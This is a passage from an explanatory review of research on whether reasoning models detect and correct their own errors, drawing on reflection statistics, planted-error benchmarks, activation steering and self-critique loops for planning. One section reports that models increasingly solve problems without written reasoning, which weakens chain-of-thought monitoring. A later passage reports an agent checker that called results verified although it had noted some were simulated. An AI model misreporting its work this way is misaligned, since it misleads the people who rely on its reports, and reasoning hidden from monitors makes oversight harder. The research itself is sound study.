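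Both shares are fractions of all problems. In an invented example, a model's first answer is right on 700 of 1,000 puzzles. Its later reasoning corrects 60 of the 300 wrong answers and changes 20 of the 700 right ones to wrong ones, so its final accuracy is 70% + 6% − 2% = 74%. Another model could also go from 70% to 74% by correcting 200 wrong answers and losing 160 right ones. The net gain is the same for both models, even though the second corrects far more of its errors and loses nearly a quarter of its right answers.

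The share repaired corresponds to (1 − p) × d × r in the earlier formula for success, but it also includes fresh attempts that happened to work.

### Few corrections, but many errors removed

In the traces Kang and colleagues studied, over 90% of the reflections confirmed an earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

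The 90% is a share of stretches of text, and a single trace can contain many of them, so it doesn't show that the models hardly ever catch their mistakes. On Math500, Qwen3-8B stated an answer about seven times per trace, which makes roughly 3,000 stretches over 500 problems. Its first answer was right 92.2% of the time and its final answer 97.4%, a net gain of 26 problems. Twenty-six corrections would make up less than 1% of the stretches but remove two thirds of the model's errors.

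The results also vary a lot between problem sets. These are averages over the eight models, calculated from the scores that Kang and colleagues list for each model:

| Problem set | Answers per trace | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.7 | 73.2% | 73.8% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.4 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% |
| AMC | 4.6 | 88.4% | 89.0% | 5% |
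| Olympiad Bench | 4.8 | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% |
| Math500 | 5.6 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% |

Kang and colleagues find it counterintuitive that the models reflect more on easier problems. On hard problems, the models spend most of the trace reaching a first answer and then reflect on it relatively little. This pattern looks like a poor use of tokens, although reflection removed the largest share of errors on Math500, where the models reflected most.

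However, part of that improvement may come from extraction errors. The extractor misread about 6% of answers, which is close to the share of first answers marked wrong for the better models on Math500. If it misread a correct first answer but read the later one correctly, the model would appear to have fixed a mistake. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that checking after the first answer corrected only five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, and all five corrections were to formatting.

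Stopping the model early gives a second estimate. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to end Qwen3-8B's reasoning at its first answer. The model then scored 94.4% on Math500, compared with 92.2% for the first answers found by the extractor and 97.4% with its full reasoning. By this measure, the later reasoning removed about half of the errors. Across all five sets, stopping at the first answer saved 30% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. That is about one more wrong answer for every four the model gave with its full reasoning.

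### Do later solutions spoil good answers?

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *FoE* that later solutions in a trace are more likely to turn a right first solution into a wrong one than the reverse, and they recommend discarding the later solutions. For Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME, later solutions spoiled a right first solution in 15.5% of cases and corrected a wrong one in 5.4%, excluding cases in which the first and later solutions were both right.

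The identity can test this claim. The model's final accuracy was 61.1%. If the later solution always became the final answer, those figures would put first-answer accuracy at about 65%, so discarding the later solutions should gain about four points. When Jiang and colleagues discarded them, accuracy rose only to 61.3%, although token use fell by nearly half. The most likely explanation is that the model often wrote a wrong alternative and then went back to its first answer. A wrong solution late in a trace therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model abandoned a correct answer. Jiang and colleagues also capped traces at 16,000 tokens, which may have hidden some repairs, since a trace cut off at the cap may have no final answer.

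Real spoiling seems to be less common. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter model give its current answer at checkpoints along the trace. In 100 of 2,936 traces (3.4%), an early answer was right and the final one wrong. That count depends on the number of checkpoints, because more of them give more chances to catch a right answer that appeared only briefly.

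There is less evidence on current models, but they differ widely. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of rebus puzzles, compares a model's first preferred answer with its final one, counting only traces where the model kept reasoning in between. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong first answers and changed 6 of 101 right ones to wrong ones, a net gain of 8.4 points. Qwen 3.7 Plus corrected 20 of 203 wrong answers and changed 4 right ones to wrong ones, a net gain of 5.4 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected only 3 of 99 wrong answers and had no net gain, if one change between two nearly identical phrases is excluded. Even for the best of these models, more than three quarters of wrong first answers led to wrong final answers.

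### What training on longer reflection changes

Models trained on longer traces tend to score higher, possibly because they have learned to correct themselves. To test this explanation, Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary language models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on traces with different amounts of reflection. They chose traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six training sets by cutting them at the first appearance of an answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each set contained 28 million tokens, so the sets with longer traces covered fewer problems.

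Training on traces cut at the sixth answer gave 4.05 points more accuracy than training on traces cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3, even though the models wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per problem. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models. Their first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3.

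Kang and colleagues also varied the share of training traces that contained a real correction, from none to all. The chance that a wrong answer would be followed by a right one stayed at around 4% to 6%. So imitating self-correction did not teach these models to correct themselves. These experiments tested longer traces in training, and giving a finished model a larger thinking budget could work differently. They do show that a model can learn to write much more checking text with almost no increase in how often it corrects its errors.

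### Why models start checking

If most checks find no error, something else must often trigger them. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, suggest that the cause is a conflict with an early guess. A model may favour an answer before it starts reasoning, and if its reasoning then leads to a different answer, it rechecks the result. In their simplest example, DeepSeek-R1 has to count the letter r in "strawberry". It initially favours two, correctly counts three, and then keeps going over the word.

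To measure the guess, Dang and colleagues made the model skip its reasoning and answer at once, 64 times per question. On the 2024 AIME, DeepSeek-R1's most common guess was right on one of the 30 problems, compared with 23 after reasoning. They then split the questions in half by how much the guesses conflicted with the reasoned answer. Across three models and three of the tasks, traces were 21% to 43% longer in the half with more conflict. The model took about as long to reach its first answer whatever the degree of conflict, so harder questions probably don't explain the longer traces.

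In one experiment, they also deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had reached an answer, which shortened the remaining text by 31% to 53%. Accuracy fell by less than a point on the letter-counting tasks and rose on the harder ones. This fits their theory, but without the question, the model also has less to check its answer against, so it might write less for that reason alone.

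Dang and colleagues' other experiment is more convincing. They trained a model on statements giving the wrong letter count for particular words, and its traces for those words averaged 455 tokens, compared with 356 after training on wrong counts for other words. For words where the model's guesses had been far off, training on the right counts cut the average trace length from 601 tokens to 412.

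A check that starts this way is only as informative as the guess behind it. If the guess is wrong on 29 problems out of 30, it will conflict with nearly every right answer, so the conflict gives almost no evidence about whether the reasoning contains an error. Dang and colleagues studied only questions with a number or a multiple-choice letter as the answer. It is less clear what would count as a first guess for a twenty-step plan, though a model might have one about whether the puzzle can be solved.

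### Rechecks along the way

A model can also find errors before it reaches a first answer, and first-answer analysis misses these. *Self-Verification Dilemma* includes them by counting rechecks, steps in which a model verifies an intermediate result it has already derived. GPT-5 labelled the steps in traces from four open models, and often a third or more were reflective. In Qwen3-8B's traces, 40% to 58% of the reflective steps were rechecks, and about 85% to 95% of those rechecks found no error.

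The exact figure depends on the labelling. In a later part of the study, GPT-5 labelled 10,000 rechecks as necessary if they found or corrected an error, and unnecessary otherwise. About 30% were necessary, at least twice the share in the first analysis. The problems were different and the researchers discarded unclear cases, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap is so large that it would be unwise to rely on either number.

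Suppressing the rechecks is a better test of their value because it shows how the model performs without them. Whenever a small classifier detected the start of a recheck, the researchers' program inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking. A weaker hint, "No need to check", could set off repeated attempts to check. Suppressing every recheck shortened traces by 11% to 13% and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, so the rechecks had evidently been catching some errors. On Math500, a small DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 87.2%, which means its errors rose by more than a third.

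In a more selective setting, the program compared each new recheck with the 30 most similar ones in the labelled collection and suppressed it only if more than 80% of those had been unnecessary. Traces became 8% to 9% shorter, and average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.6 points. A program can therefore remove many rechecks with little effect on average accuracy, provided that it can identify the useful ones.

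Larger changes of direction are rarer. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a shift in approach partway through about 6% of traces. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 2.6% of traces with a shift ended in a right answer, compared with 16.4% of the others. As with long traces, the low accuracy may only mean that the models were stuck.

### What these counts mean for plans

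A high share of confirmatory checks doesn't by itself show that a model checks badly. Suppose, for illustration, that 98% of a model's plans are sound and each check takes 500 tokens. Even a perfect checker would confirm 98% of the plans and use an average of 25,000 tokens for each flaw it found. That would be wasteful in a quiz but worthwhile if the plan will move somebody's money. To judge how well a model checks, researchers need to look at what it does after a wrong answer, because the overall share of confirmatory checks mixes those cases with all the right answers.

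Mathematics may also be a poor guide to how models check plans. Checking the answer to a competition problem often means solving it again, perhaps with the same mistake. A plan can be checked step by step against stated rules, which should make its flaws easier to find. But the model has to keep track of the state after every action, and one error can make an illegal step look legal.

A model can also catch a flaw before it finishes its first plan. In the blocks puzzle, it might write "pick up A", realise that B has to go on C first, and change course. First-answer analysis would count this as a correct first try, although it is the kind of recognition that a planning study is meant to measure. Some of the gains in first-answer accuracy could therefore come from better detection earlier in the trace. To find out, researchers would have to validate partial plans as well as complete ones, much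 as others rebuild search trees from game traces.

*TuringSpace* (2026) tests models on interactive visual puzzles, a task closer to planning. Failures typically began with one wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen, which formed in the first steps and persisted through later reasoning. The model switched to the correct belief in 6.5% of attempts, almost always after the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved. Sometimes it worked out the correct solution and then returned to its first belief. It also tended to invent evidence for that belief, especially when it reasoned for longer.

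### Checks that leave no text

All of these methods assume that the written trace records the checking, and that assumption is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without any written working. The previous maximum was about six minutes. The trend will probably continue, since *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study, found that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text in their initial training.

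A person can check the five-step blocks plan in under a minute, so a model with this ability may well be able to check it without writing anything down. The first plan it writes could already be a corrected version of one that never appeared in the trace. Models can also repair a planted error without mentioning it. A trace with no visible checks is therefore weak evidence that the model did not check. Reviews of saved plans still work for these models because the detection score does not depend on how much checking the model wrote out.

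## Planting errors to see whether a model notices them

Models' natural reasoning traces contain few clear cases of a mistake followed by a correction. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* that traces ending in a right answer were usually right throughout, while errors in traces ending in a wrong answer usually persisted to the end. Because labelling every step to find the exceptions would be very expensive, they planted errors, as many other researchers have done. The experimenter then knows where the mistake is and what the right step would have been, and can show every model the same mistake.

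Experimenters usually start with a partial solution, often one the model wrote itself. They put an error in one step, delete everything after that step, and let the model continue as though it had written the whole text. Many companies do not allow this with their closed models, so most of the evidence comes from open ones.

A model can correct a planted error openly, correct it silently, or carry it through to a wrong answer. *Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gives examples of all three from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. One partial solution gave 40 − 7 as 89 instead of 33. Gemini 3 Flash used 33 and remarked that the solution had a typo. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the solution for mistakes, then used 33 without mentioning the 89. On another problem, GPT-4o-mini received 42 + 14 = 54, halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28.

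Grading only final answers would not distinguish Gemini's response from Mistral's, while counting only explicit corrections would score Mistral's as a failure. Silent correction is also hard to interpret, because the model may have noticed the error or may have redone the sum without comparing the two results.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested 13 models on 100 problems for each type of error. An arithmetic error planted in a partial solution cut the accuracy of Ministral 3B, a very small model, from 80% to 22%. GPT 5.2's accuracy fell only from 99% to 92%, and the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did not fall. But Gemini's output mentioned a typo, which suggests that it treated the partial solution as somebody else's work. A model might respond differently to a mistake in its own text.

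### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models correct a planted error by placing the same wrong text in the user's message in one version and at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues, in the other. If a model corrects the error only in the user's message, it evidently had the knowledge to correct the error in its own reply but did not use it.

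The benchmark has three parts: 286 trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 with the answer 3; 1,313 GSM8K problems with errors written by GPT-4.1; and 448 harder mathematics problems with genuine errors from other language models. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own text) ÷ (accuracy with the error in the user's text).

Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer on 65.2% of the GSM8K problems when the error was in the user's text, but on only 1.9% when the error was in its own. Its blind spot, the proportional drop in accuracy between the two conditions, was 1 − 0.019 ÷ 0.652, or 97%. The average blind spot for 14 non-reasoning models was 64.5%.

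Appending "Wait" to the model's own text, as in budget forcing, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table gives the average accuracies.

| Problems | Error in own text | Same error in user's text | Error in own text, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so a model that doubted everything would also do well. The gain from "Wait" shows that these models could correct the errors once prompted to look, but it doesn't show that they would leave correct work unchanged.

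Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and some corrected errors in their own text slightly more often than errors in the user's. Qwen3-14B is a good comparison because it can run with thinking on or off. When the errors were in its own text, its average accuracy was 11.7% with thinking off, 84.3% with thinking on, and 86.8% with thinking off and "Wait" appended. Tsui limited outputs to 1,024 tokens, so most of the advantage of thinking here seems to come from starting a check rather than from reasoning for a long time.

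Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In four common datasets for training non-reasoning models, the median example contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while in two large sets of reasoning traces the medians are 30 and 170 such words. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%. Part of that reduction came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors, which also lowers the ratio. But when the errors were in its own text, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

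The effect also appears outside arithmetic. One of Tsui's other tasks requires the model to track objects while people swap them, which is similar to tracking the state of a plan. Llama-3.3-70B reached the right answer 93.1% of the time when the error was in the user's text and 12.7% of the time when the error was in its own.

### Correcting an error without mentioning it

Tsui scored final answers, whereas Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, counted how often a model openly rejected a planted claim. They changed only the claim's label, presenting it as the model's own thought, a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the model's stored memory. In every version, they told the model to audit its reasoning.

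Llama-3.3-70B rejected none of 30 wrong arithmetic claims placed in its own thoughts, but rejected 26 of the 30 when they were presented as memories. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, relabelling the claims significantly increased how often the model openly corrected them, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating the claim inside the model's thoughts hardly helped, so drawing attention to it cannot explain most of the gain. For one model, a general warning that earlier thoughts might contain errors reduced the rate of open correction from 16.7% to 3.3%.

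Final answers changed much less. Models often worked out the right value and used it without saying that the earlier one was wrong, so a study that counts only explicit corrections can greatly underestimate how well a model recovers. The results probably differ from Tsui's because the audit instruction gave the models a reason to redo the calculation even when the claim was in their own thoughts. Chen and colleagues used only 30 tasks per combination. They also selected tasks on which the model had failed to correct the error without being asked, so their percentages do not estimate how often models miss errors in ordinary use.

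Reasoning models again had less to gain. The small model gpt-oss-20B already rejected 76.7% of the claims in its own thoughts, and DeepSeek-R1 rejected all of them under every label. For models that have a blind spot, *Cross-Context Review* (2026) suggests having them review their work in a fresh session.

### Does correction within one answer work?

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict Tsui, as it reports robust self-correction within a single answer, even in models not trained for long reasoning. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, a larger model altered a number, an operation or a key phrase, and the first model then finished the solution. In one case, the problem set overtime pay at 1.2 times the normal rate, and the larger model changed this to 1.5 in the solution.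 Llama 3.3 70B calculated with 1.5, noticed that this contradicted the problem, and recalculated.

But such recoveries were far from reliable. On GSM8K, that model's accuracy fell from 96.4% without a planted error to 43.1% with one. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 61.6 percentage points across six models, excluding DeepSeek-R1, whose accuracy fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%. On the harder MATH500 problems, the same six models' accuracy fell by about 30 points on average.

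These numbers are compatible with Tsui's. Llama 3.3 70B lost 55% of its normal accuracy after a planted error, and its blind spot on Tsui's version of GSM8K was 69%. The percentages have different baselines, since Silver and colleagues compare with unaltered solutions and Tsui with errors in the user's text. But in both, the model often failed to correct an error and sometimes succeeded. "Robust" in the abstract of Silver and colleagues means that correction appeared in every model they tested, not that any particular error was likely to be corrected.

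The style of the partial solution also affects how well a model recovers from a planted error. QwQ, an early reasoning model, got 66.4% of GSM8K problems right when the error was in an opening it had written itself, but only 24.0% when another model had written the opening. In the second case, it often did not question its own reasoning as it usually does. So when an experimenter plants an error in unfamiliar prose, a model may do poorly partly because of the style.

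### What recovery costs in tokens

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran a more favourable test in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They tested nine open reasoning models on 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine had solved. They cut each model's trace at five points, from a tenth to nine tenths of the way through, made one of seven changes, and sampled eight continuations. The changes included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia and a correct step written by another model. They counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

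Most of the models were robust on nearly every problem. However, they could already solve these problems, so they may sometimes have recovered by solving the problem again without identifying the planted error. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst, and early changes did more damage than late ones. Similarly, *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that an error in the first step had a disproportionate effect on the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models.

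Recovering from a wrong step took extra reasoning, lengthening the trace by 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models. Some of that increase came from the interruption itself, because even a correct step by another model lengthened most traces. Subtracting the effect of the correct step leaves an increase of 3 to 18 percentage points. The ninth model, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote 390% more after a wrong step but 404% more after a correct one, so it seems to have reacted to the change in its trace rather than the error. The paper's headline increases of more than 200% come mostly from irrelevant text and from this model.

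An increase of 9% to 32% would add 900 to 3,200 tokens for a model that normally uses 10,000 on a problem, and a tight thinking budget may not allow the extra tokens.

Von Recum and colleagues also found that expressions of doubt such as "wait" became more frequent just after a change and returned to normal within about five sentences. Rewriting the whole trace up to that point in a more assertive style, without changing its content, reduced doubt below its usual level and lowered accuracy. For several models, rewriting just the first tenth of the trace also shortened the reasoning by about 60%. Doubt therefore seems to help models recover, even though most of the checks it introduces confirm what they already had. Appending "Wait" after a wrong step raised robustness by less than one percentage point, presumably because these models were already close to the maximum.

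In a separate test, models had to find the first wrong step in a supplied trace. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B did much better than the non-thinking version on word sorting (50.8% against 2.8%) and logical deduction (76.8% against 57.2%). On arithmetic and on tracking swapped objects, the two versions were within one percentage point of each other. The two versions were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning length, but it suggests the benefit depends heavily on the kind of error.

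### Right answers after wrong traces

Phan and colleagues studied what happens when a reasoning model never openly corrects a planted error. For each problem in GSM8K and MATH500, they had GPT-5 write the first part of a solution, including an arithmetic mistake. They placed this text at the start of the model's trace and let the model finish both the trace and the answer. They graded the trace's conclusion and the final answer separately.

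In one example, the planted text contains 3 + 4 = 6. The model carries the error through its trace and concludes that the answer is $20. After the trace ends, it writes a short solution with the right answer, $18, without mentioning that anything was wrong.

Silent recovery, where a model gives the right answer after a wrong trace without openly correcting the error, was the most common outcome for three models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces. On GSM8K, they recovered silently in 55% to 78% of cases and corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and recovered silently in another 20.1%. On MATH500, it corrected 81.9% openly. GPT-5's prose style may partly explain why the R1-trained models rarely corrected errors openly, since style had a large effect on QwQ and the models of von Recum and colleagues.

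Phan and colleagues also tested whether the silent recoveries occurred because the models had memorised the answers, or because they had ignored the trace and solved the problem afresh. To test for memorisation, they used newly written problems. To test whether the models ignored the trace, they hid the question in one version, leaving only the faulty trace, and in another made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". The recoveries persisted in all three tests.

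In both versions, the model can still redo the arithmetic. If a trace contains 3 + 4 = 6, the model can recompute 3 + 4 and get 7 without noticing the 6. Silent recovery therefore shows that the error did not determine the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model detected the error.

Silent recovery almost disappeared on the original problems, which had no planted errors. The highest rate was 1.9% of all GSM8K problems, for the R1 model with 8 billion parameters. That model's trace was wrong on 17.5% of the problems, and about one in nine of those wrong traces led to a right answer. In the other combinations of model and problem set, between zero and 9% of wrong traces did. These figures leave out errors that a model corrected before its trace ended, but they are still far below the recovery rates for planted errors.

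### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues then looked for signs of silent recovery inside the models. As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers took 1,000 GSM8K questions and compared two runs for each. In the ordinary run, both the trace and the answer were right. In the other, a planted error made the trace wrong, but the answer was still right. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer and calculated

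v = average over questions of (h_planted − h_ordinary),

where h is the averaged activation at a chosen layer. They call v the critique vector. To find out what it represents, they calculated which words it makes the model more likely to write. For two of the models, these included "Wait", "Nope", "wrongly" and the Chinese for "but actually".

Only one of the two runs has an error in its trace, so the vector might reflect the presence of faulty text rather than whether the model recovers. However, Phan and colleagues report that recovered and unrecovered runs had distinguishable activations even though both had faulty traces.

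They also changed the models' behaviour by adding a multiple of the vector as the model wrote:

h_new = h + αv.

A positive α should make the model more critical and a negative α less so. On GSM8K problems with planted errors, Qwen3-4B reached the right answer 77% of the time without steering, nearly 90% with α = 1, and just over 50% with α = −1. The sampling method was different here, which may explain why 77% is higher than the 63% in the earlier test. Steering also helped the model find the wrong step in a given solution, though only by about 4 or 5 percentage points. In one case, a supplied calculation gave 7 + 2 + 20 as 30. The unsteered model checked this twice and got 30 both times, while the steered one found that the sum was 29.

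Steering also made Qwen3-4B more likely to reject correct solutions. The benefit on ordinary competition problems was small. No model solved more than one additional problem out of 30 on the 2024 AIME, and on the 2025 AIME one model solved two more while the others solved the same number as before.

In the same experiments, budget forcing raised accuracy on planted errors in every model, and steering raised it further. This is direct evidence that more reasoning can help a model recover from an error in its trace, at least when the model did not make the error itself.

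Tsui found a related direction by comparing activations for errors in the user's text with those for errors in the model's own. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations towards those for user errors raised its accuracy on GSM8K errors in its own text from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%. With a random shift of the same size, accuracy stayed below 3%. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it probably works through a different mechanism.

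### Planted slips and a model's own mistakes

Anyone can find a planted arithmetic slip by redoing the line, but many planning mistakes don't show up when a step is checked on its own. In the blocks plan, the illegal step five resembles an arithmetic slip. It results from picking up A at step three, which looks like progress. To recognise picking up A as a mistake, a model has to think ahead to what the goal will require.

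Models also seem to have more trouble with errors they made themselves, even in arithmetic. Tsui collected wrong solutions by small models and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 12.4% of its own errors on the easier problems in one collection, compared with 65.2% of the errors planted in GSM8K. Some of this gap is due to selection, because a model's finished work contains only the errors it didn't catch while working, and it makes more errors on problems it can't solve.

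Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) largely avoided that problem in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to multiply four-digit numbers and solve small Sudokus. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by text that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct step. For comparison, they collected natural errors from versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions. These versions never corrected themselves, so few of their errors can have already passed an earlier check.

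The version of Qwen2.5 trained on planted errors recognised 94% of planted Sudoku errors but only 8% of natural ones. In multiplication, Gemma 3's rate fell from 83% for planted errors to 20% for natural ones. The program that generated the planted errors could exactly reproduce 99% of a sample of Gemma's natural errors, so the planted errors were realistic, but they occurred in different places from natural ones. A natural error occurs where the model assigns the wrong step a high probability, so the model will probably make the same mistake when it checks that step. Some models even flagged a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again.

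This may also explain why training on corrections reduced Tsui's blind spot but did not help the models in Kang and colleagues' study, which measured corrections of natural errors rather than planted ones. A model can learn to respond to mistakes that look out of place without getting better at noticing mistakes that look right to it.

There is weaker evidence that models' natural errors shift from calculation to strategy as the models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) compared three older models. In GPT-3.5, 62% of errors were classified as calculation errors, compared with only 22% in the more accurate DeepSeek-Chat, most of whose errors came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly. DeepSeek-Chat also corrected a smaller share of its errors (5 of 30, compared with 45 of 168 for GPT-3.5). The pattern is plausible, but this study can't establish it, because the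 confidence intervals overlap, the models classified their own errors, and the percentages are consistent with samples of only eight or nine errors per model.

Long tasks resemble planning more closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced natural mistakes in the records of AI agents that failed multi-step tasks. In 68 runs, evidence of the mistake appeared before its consequences did. The agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. In one of those 19, a checker noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. When agents did change course, they typically chose a new action but kept the false belief behind the old one. Because the sample included only failed runs, it would have missed runs that succeeded because an agent caught its mistake in time, so these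 figures probably understate how often agents do so.

High recovery rates on planted errors should therefore be treated as an upper estimate of how well a model will catch its own planning mistakes. For planning puzzles, researchers can often avoid this problem by using natural errors, which validators and solvers can label automatically. They can cut each of the model's own flawed plans right after the wrong step and let the model continue with different thinking budgets. In the blocks plan, the cut would come after step three, before any rule has been broken.

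Planted errors would still be useful as a comparison. An experimenter could insert an illegal step at the same point in a second group of plans, and a correct step written by another model in a third group to measure false alarms. Silver and colleagues suggest making planted errors more natural by choosing a wrong continuation that the model itself rates as likely. If a larger thinking budget helped the model catch the illegal steps but not its own errors, the extra reasoning would be improving its proofreading more than its judgement of plans.

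## Prompting a model to criticise its own plan

A researcher can also ask the model, in a second prompt, to check a plan it has written, and let it try again if it reports a flaw. The model then has to find its own mistakes instead of planted ones. The critique prompt directs extra inference-time reasoning to checking, whereas a model with a larger thinking budget may use the extra tokens for something else.

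The early studies of critique loops found that GPT-4 was a poor judge of its own plans. In a later study, Google DeepMind raised a model's success rate on blocks tasks from about 50% to almost 90%. To compare these results, it helps to know how likely a plan is to be correct when the critic approves it.

### What a critic's approval is worth

Suppose each plan is right with probability p. The critic accepts sound plans at rate s and flawed ones at rate f, and the model keeps writing new plans until the critic accepts one. (This f is 1 − d in the earlier notation, where the letter f stood for false alarms.) A share ps of all attempts are sound and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f are flawed and accepted. If the attempts are independent, the accepted plan is therefore sound with probability

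ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f),

and the expected number of attempts is 1 ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f).

If p = 0.5 and s = 0.9, a critic that accepts 80% of flawed plans gives a final accuracy of 53%, after an average of 1.2 attempts. If it accepts only 20% of them, the accuracy is 82%, after 1.8 attempts. Allowing more retries does not raise these accuracies, because the loop stops as soon as the critic accepts a plan. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this point for any imperfect verifier. Resampling cannot lower the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, so accuracy has a ceiling at any compute budget. When the paper's experiments used unit tests to check programs and penalised accepted wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

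The formula is easier to use with odds, because the critic's approval multiplies the odds that a plan is sound by s ÷ f. Approval from a critic that accepts everything leaves the odds unchanged. Raising the probability that a plan is sound from 50% to 99% takes a ratio of 99, so with s = 0.9 the critic must accept fewer than one flawed plan in a hundred. Real critics can fall far short of this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifiers, cites a language model that produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on the MATH-500 problems. If those are shares of the wrong and right answers respectively, the model's ratio is 2.5, which would raise the probability from 50% to 71%.

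Such percentages can be shares of different things. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), in which models write and revise logic programs, defines its false-accept rate as the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. By that definition, a critic that accepts 20% of flawed plans and 90% of sound ones has a rate of only 2.4% if 90% of the plans are sound. *ReFlect* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 76% to 98% for nine ways of checking answers, including an oracle with access to the correct answers. An oracle should never accept a wrong answer, so those figures can't be values of f.

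The independence assumption also often fails, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model solves half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so p still averages 0.5. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, accuracy is 98% on the easy tasks and 33% on the hard ones, for an average of 65% instead of 82%. On the hard tasks, the model usually keeps producing flawed plans until the critic wrongly accepts one. If the model could never solve these tasks, a long enough loop would return a flawed plan for every one. Stopping the loop after a few attempts and returning no plan avoids some of these errors.

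The critic's mistakes can also be correlated with the planner's, for example when the model has misunderstood a rule. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that use language as feedback, concludes that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the generator's blind spots. But most loops include the failed plans and criticisms in the next prompt, so good criticism could raise p from one attempt to the next.

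### The early negative results

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld tasks. GPT-4 wrote a plan under one prompt and checked it under another, for up to 15 rounds per task. It solved 40 tasks when it wrote a single plan for each, 55 when it critiqued its own plans, and 88 when VAL, an external plan validator, critiqued them instead.

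The self-critique runs ended with 45 flawed plans, of which GPT-4 had accepted 38 (84%). This percentage is not an estimate of f, because it leaves out flawed plans that GPT-4 rejected in earlier rounds. The loop stops as soon as GPT-4 accepts a plan, so a flawed plan can be final only if GPT-4 accepted it or ran out of rounds.

Stechly and colleagues, from the same group, provide a better estimate. Across 500 blocks plans, GPT-4 accepted 64 of the 345 flawed ones (19%) and rejected 24 of the 155 sound ones (15%). With p = 0.4 and these error rates, the formula predicts 75% accuracy after an average of 2.2 attempts. The actual loop reached 55% after 3.5. If GPT-4 always solved 40 of the 100 tasks and never solved the other 60, the same critic would have given 40% accuracy after about 3.6 attempts. The actual accuracy lies between these two predictions, so many retries probably went to tasks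 that GPT-4 could hardly ever solve.

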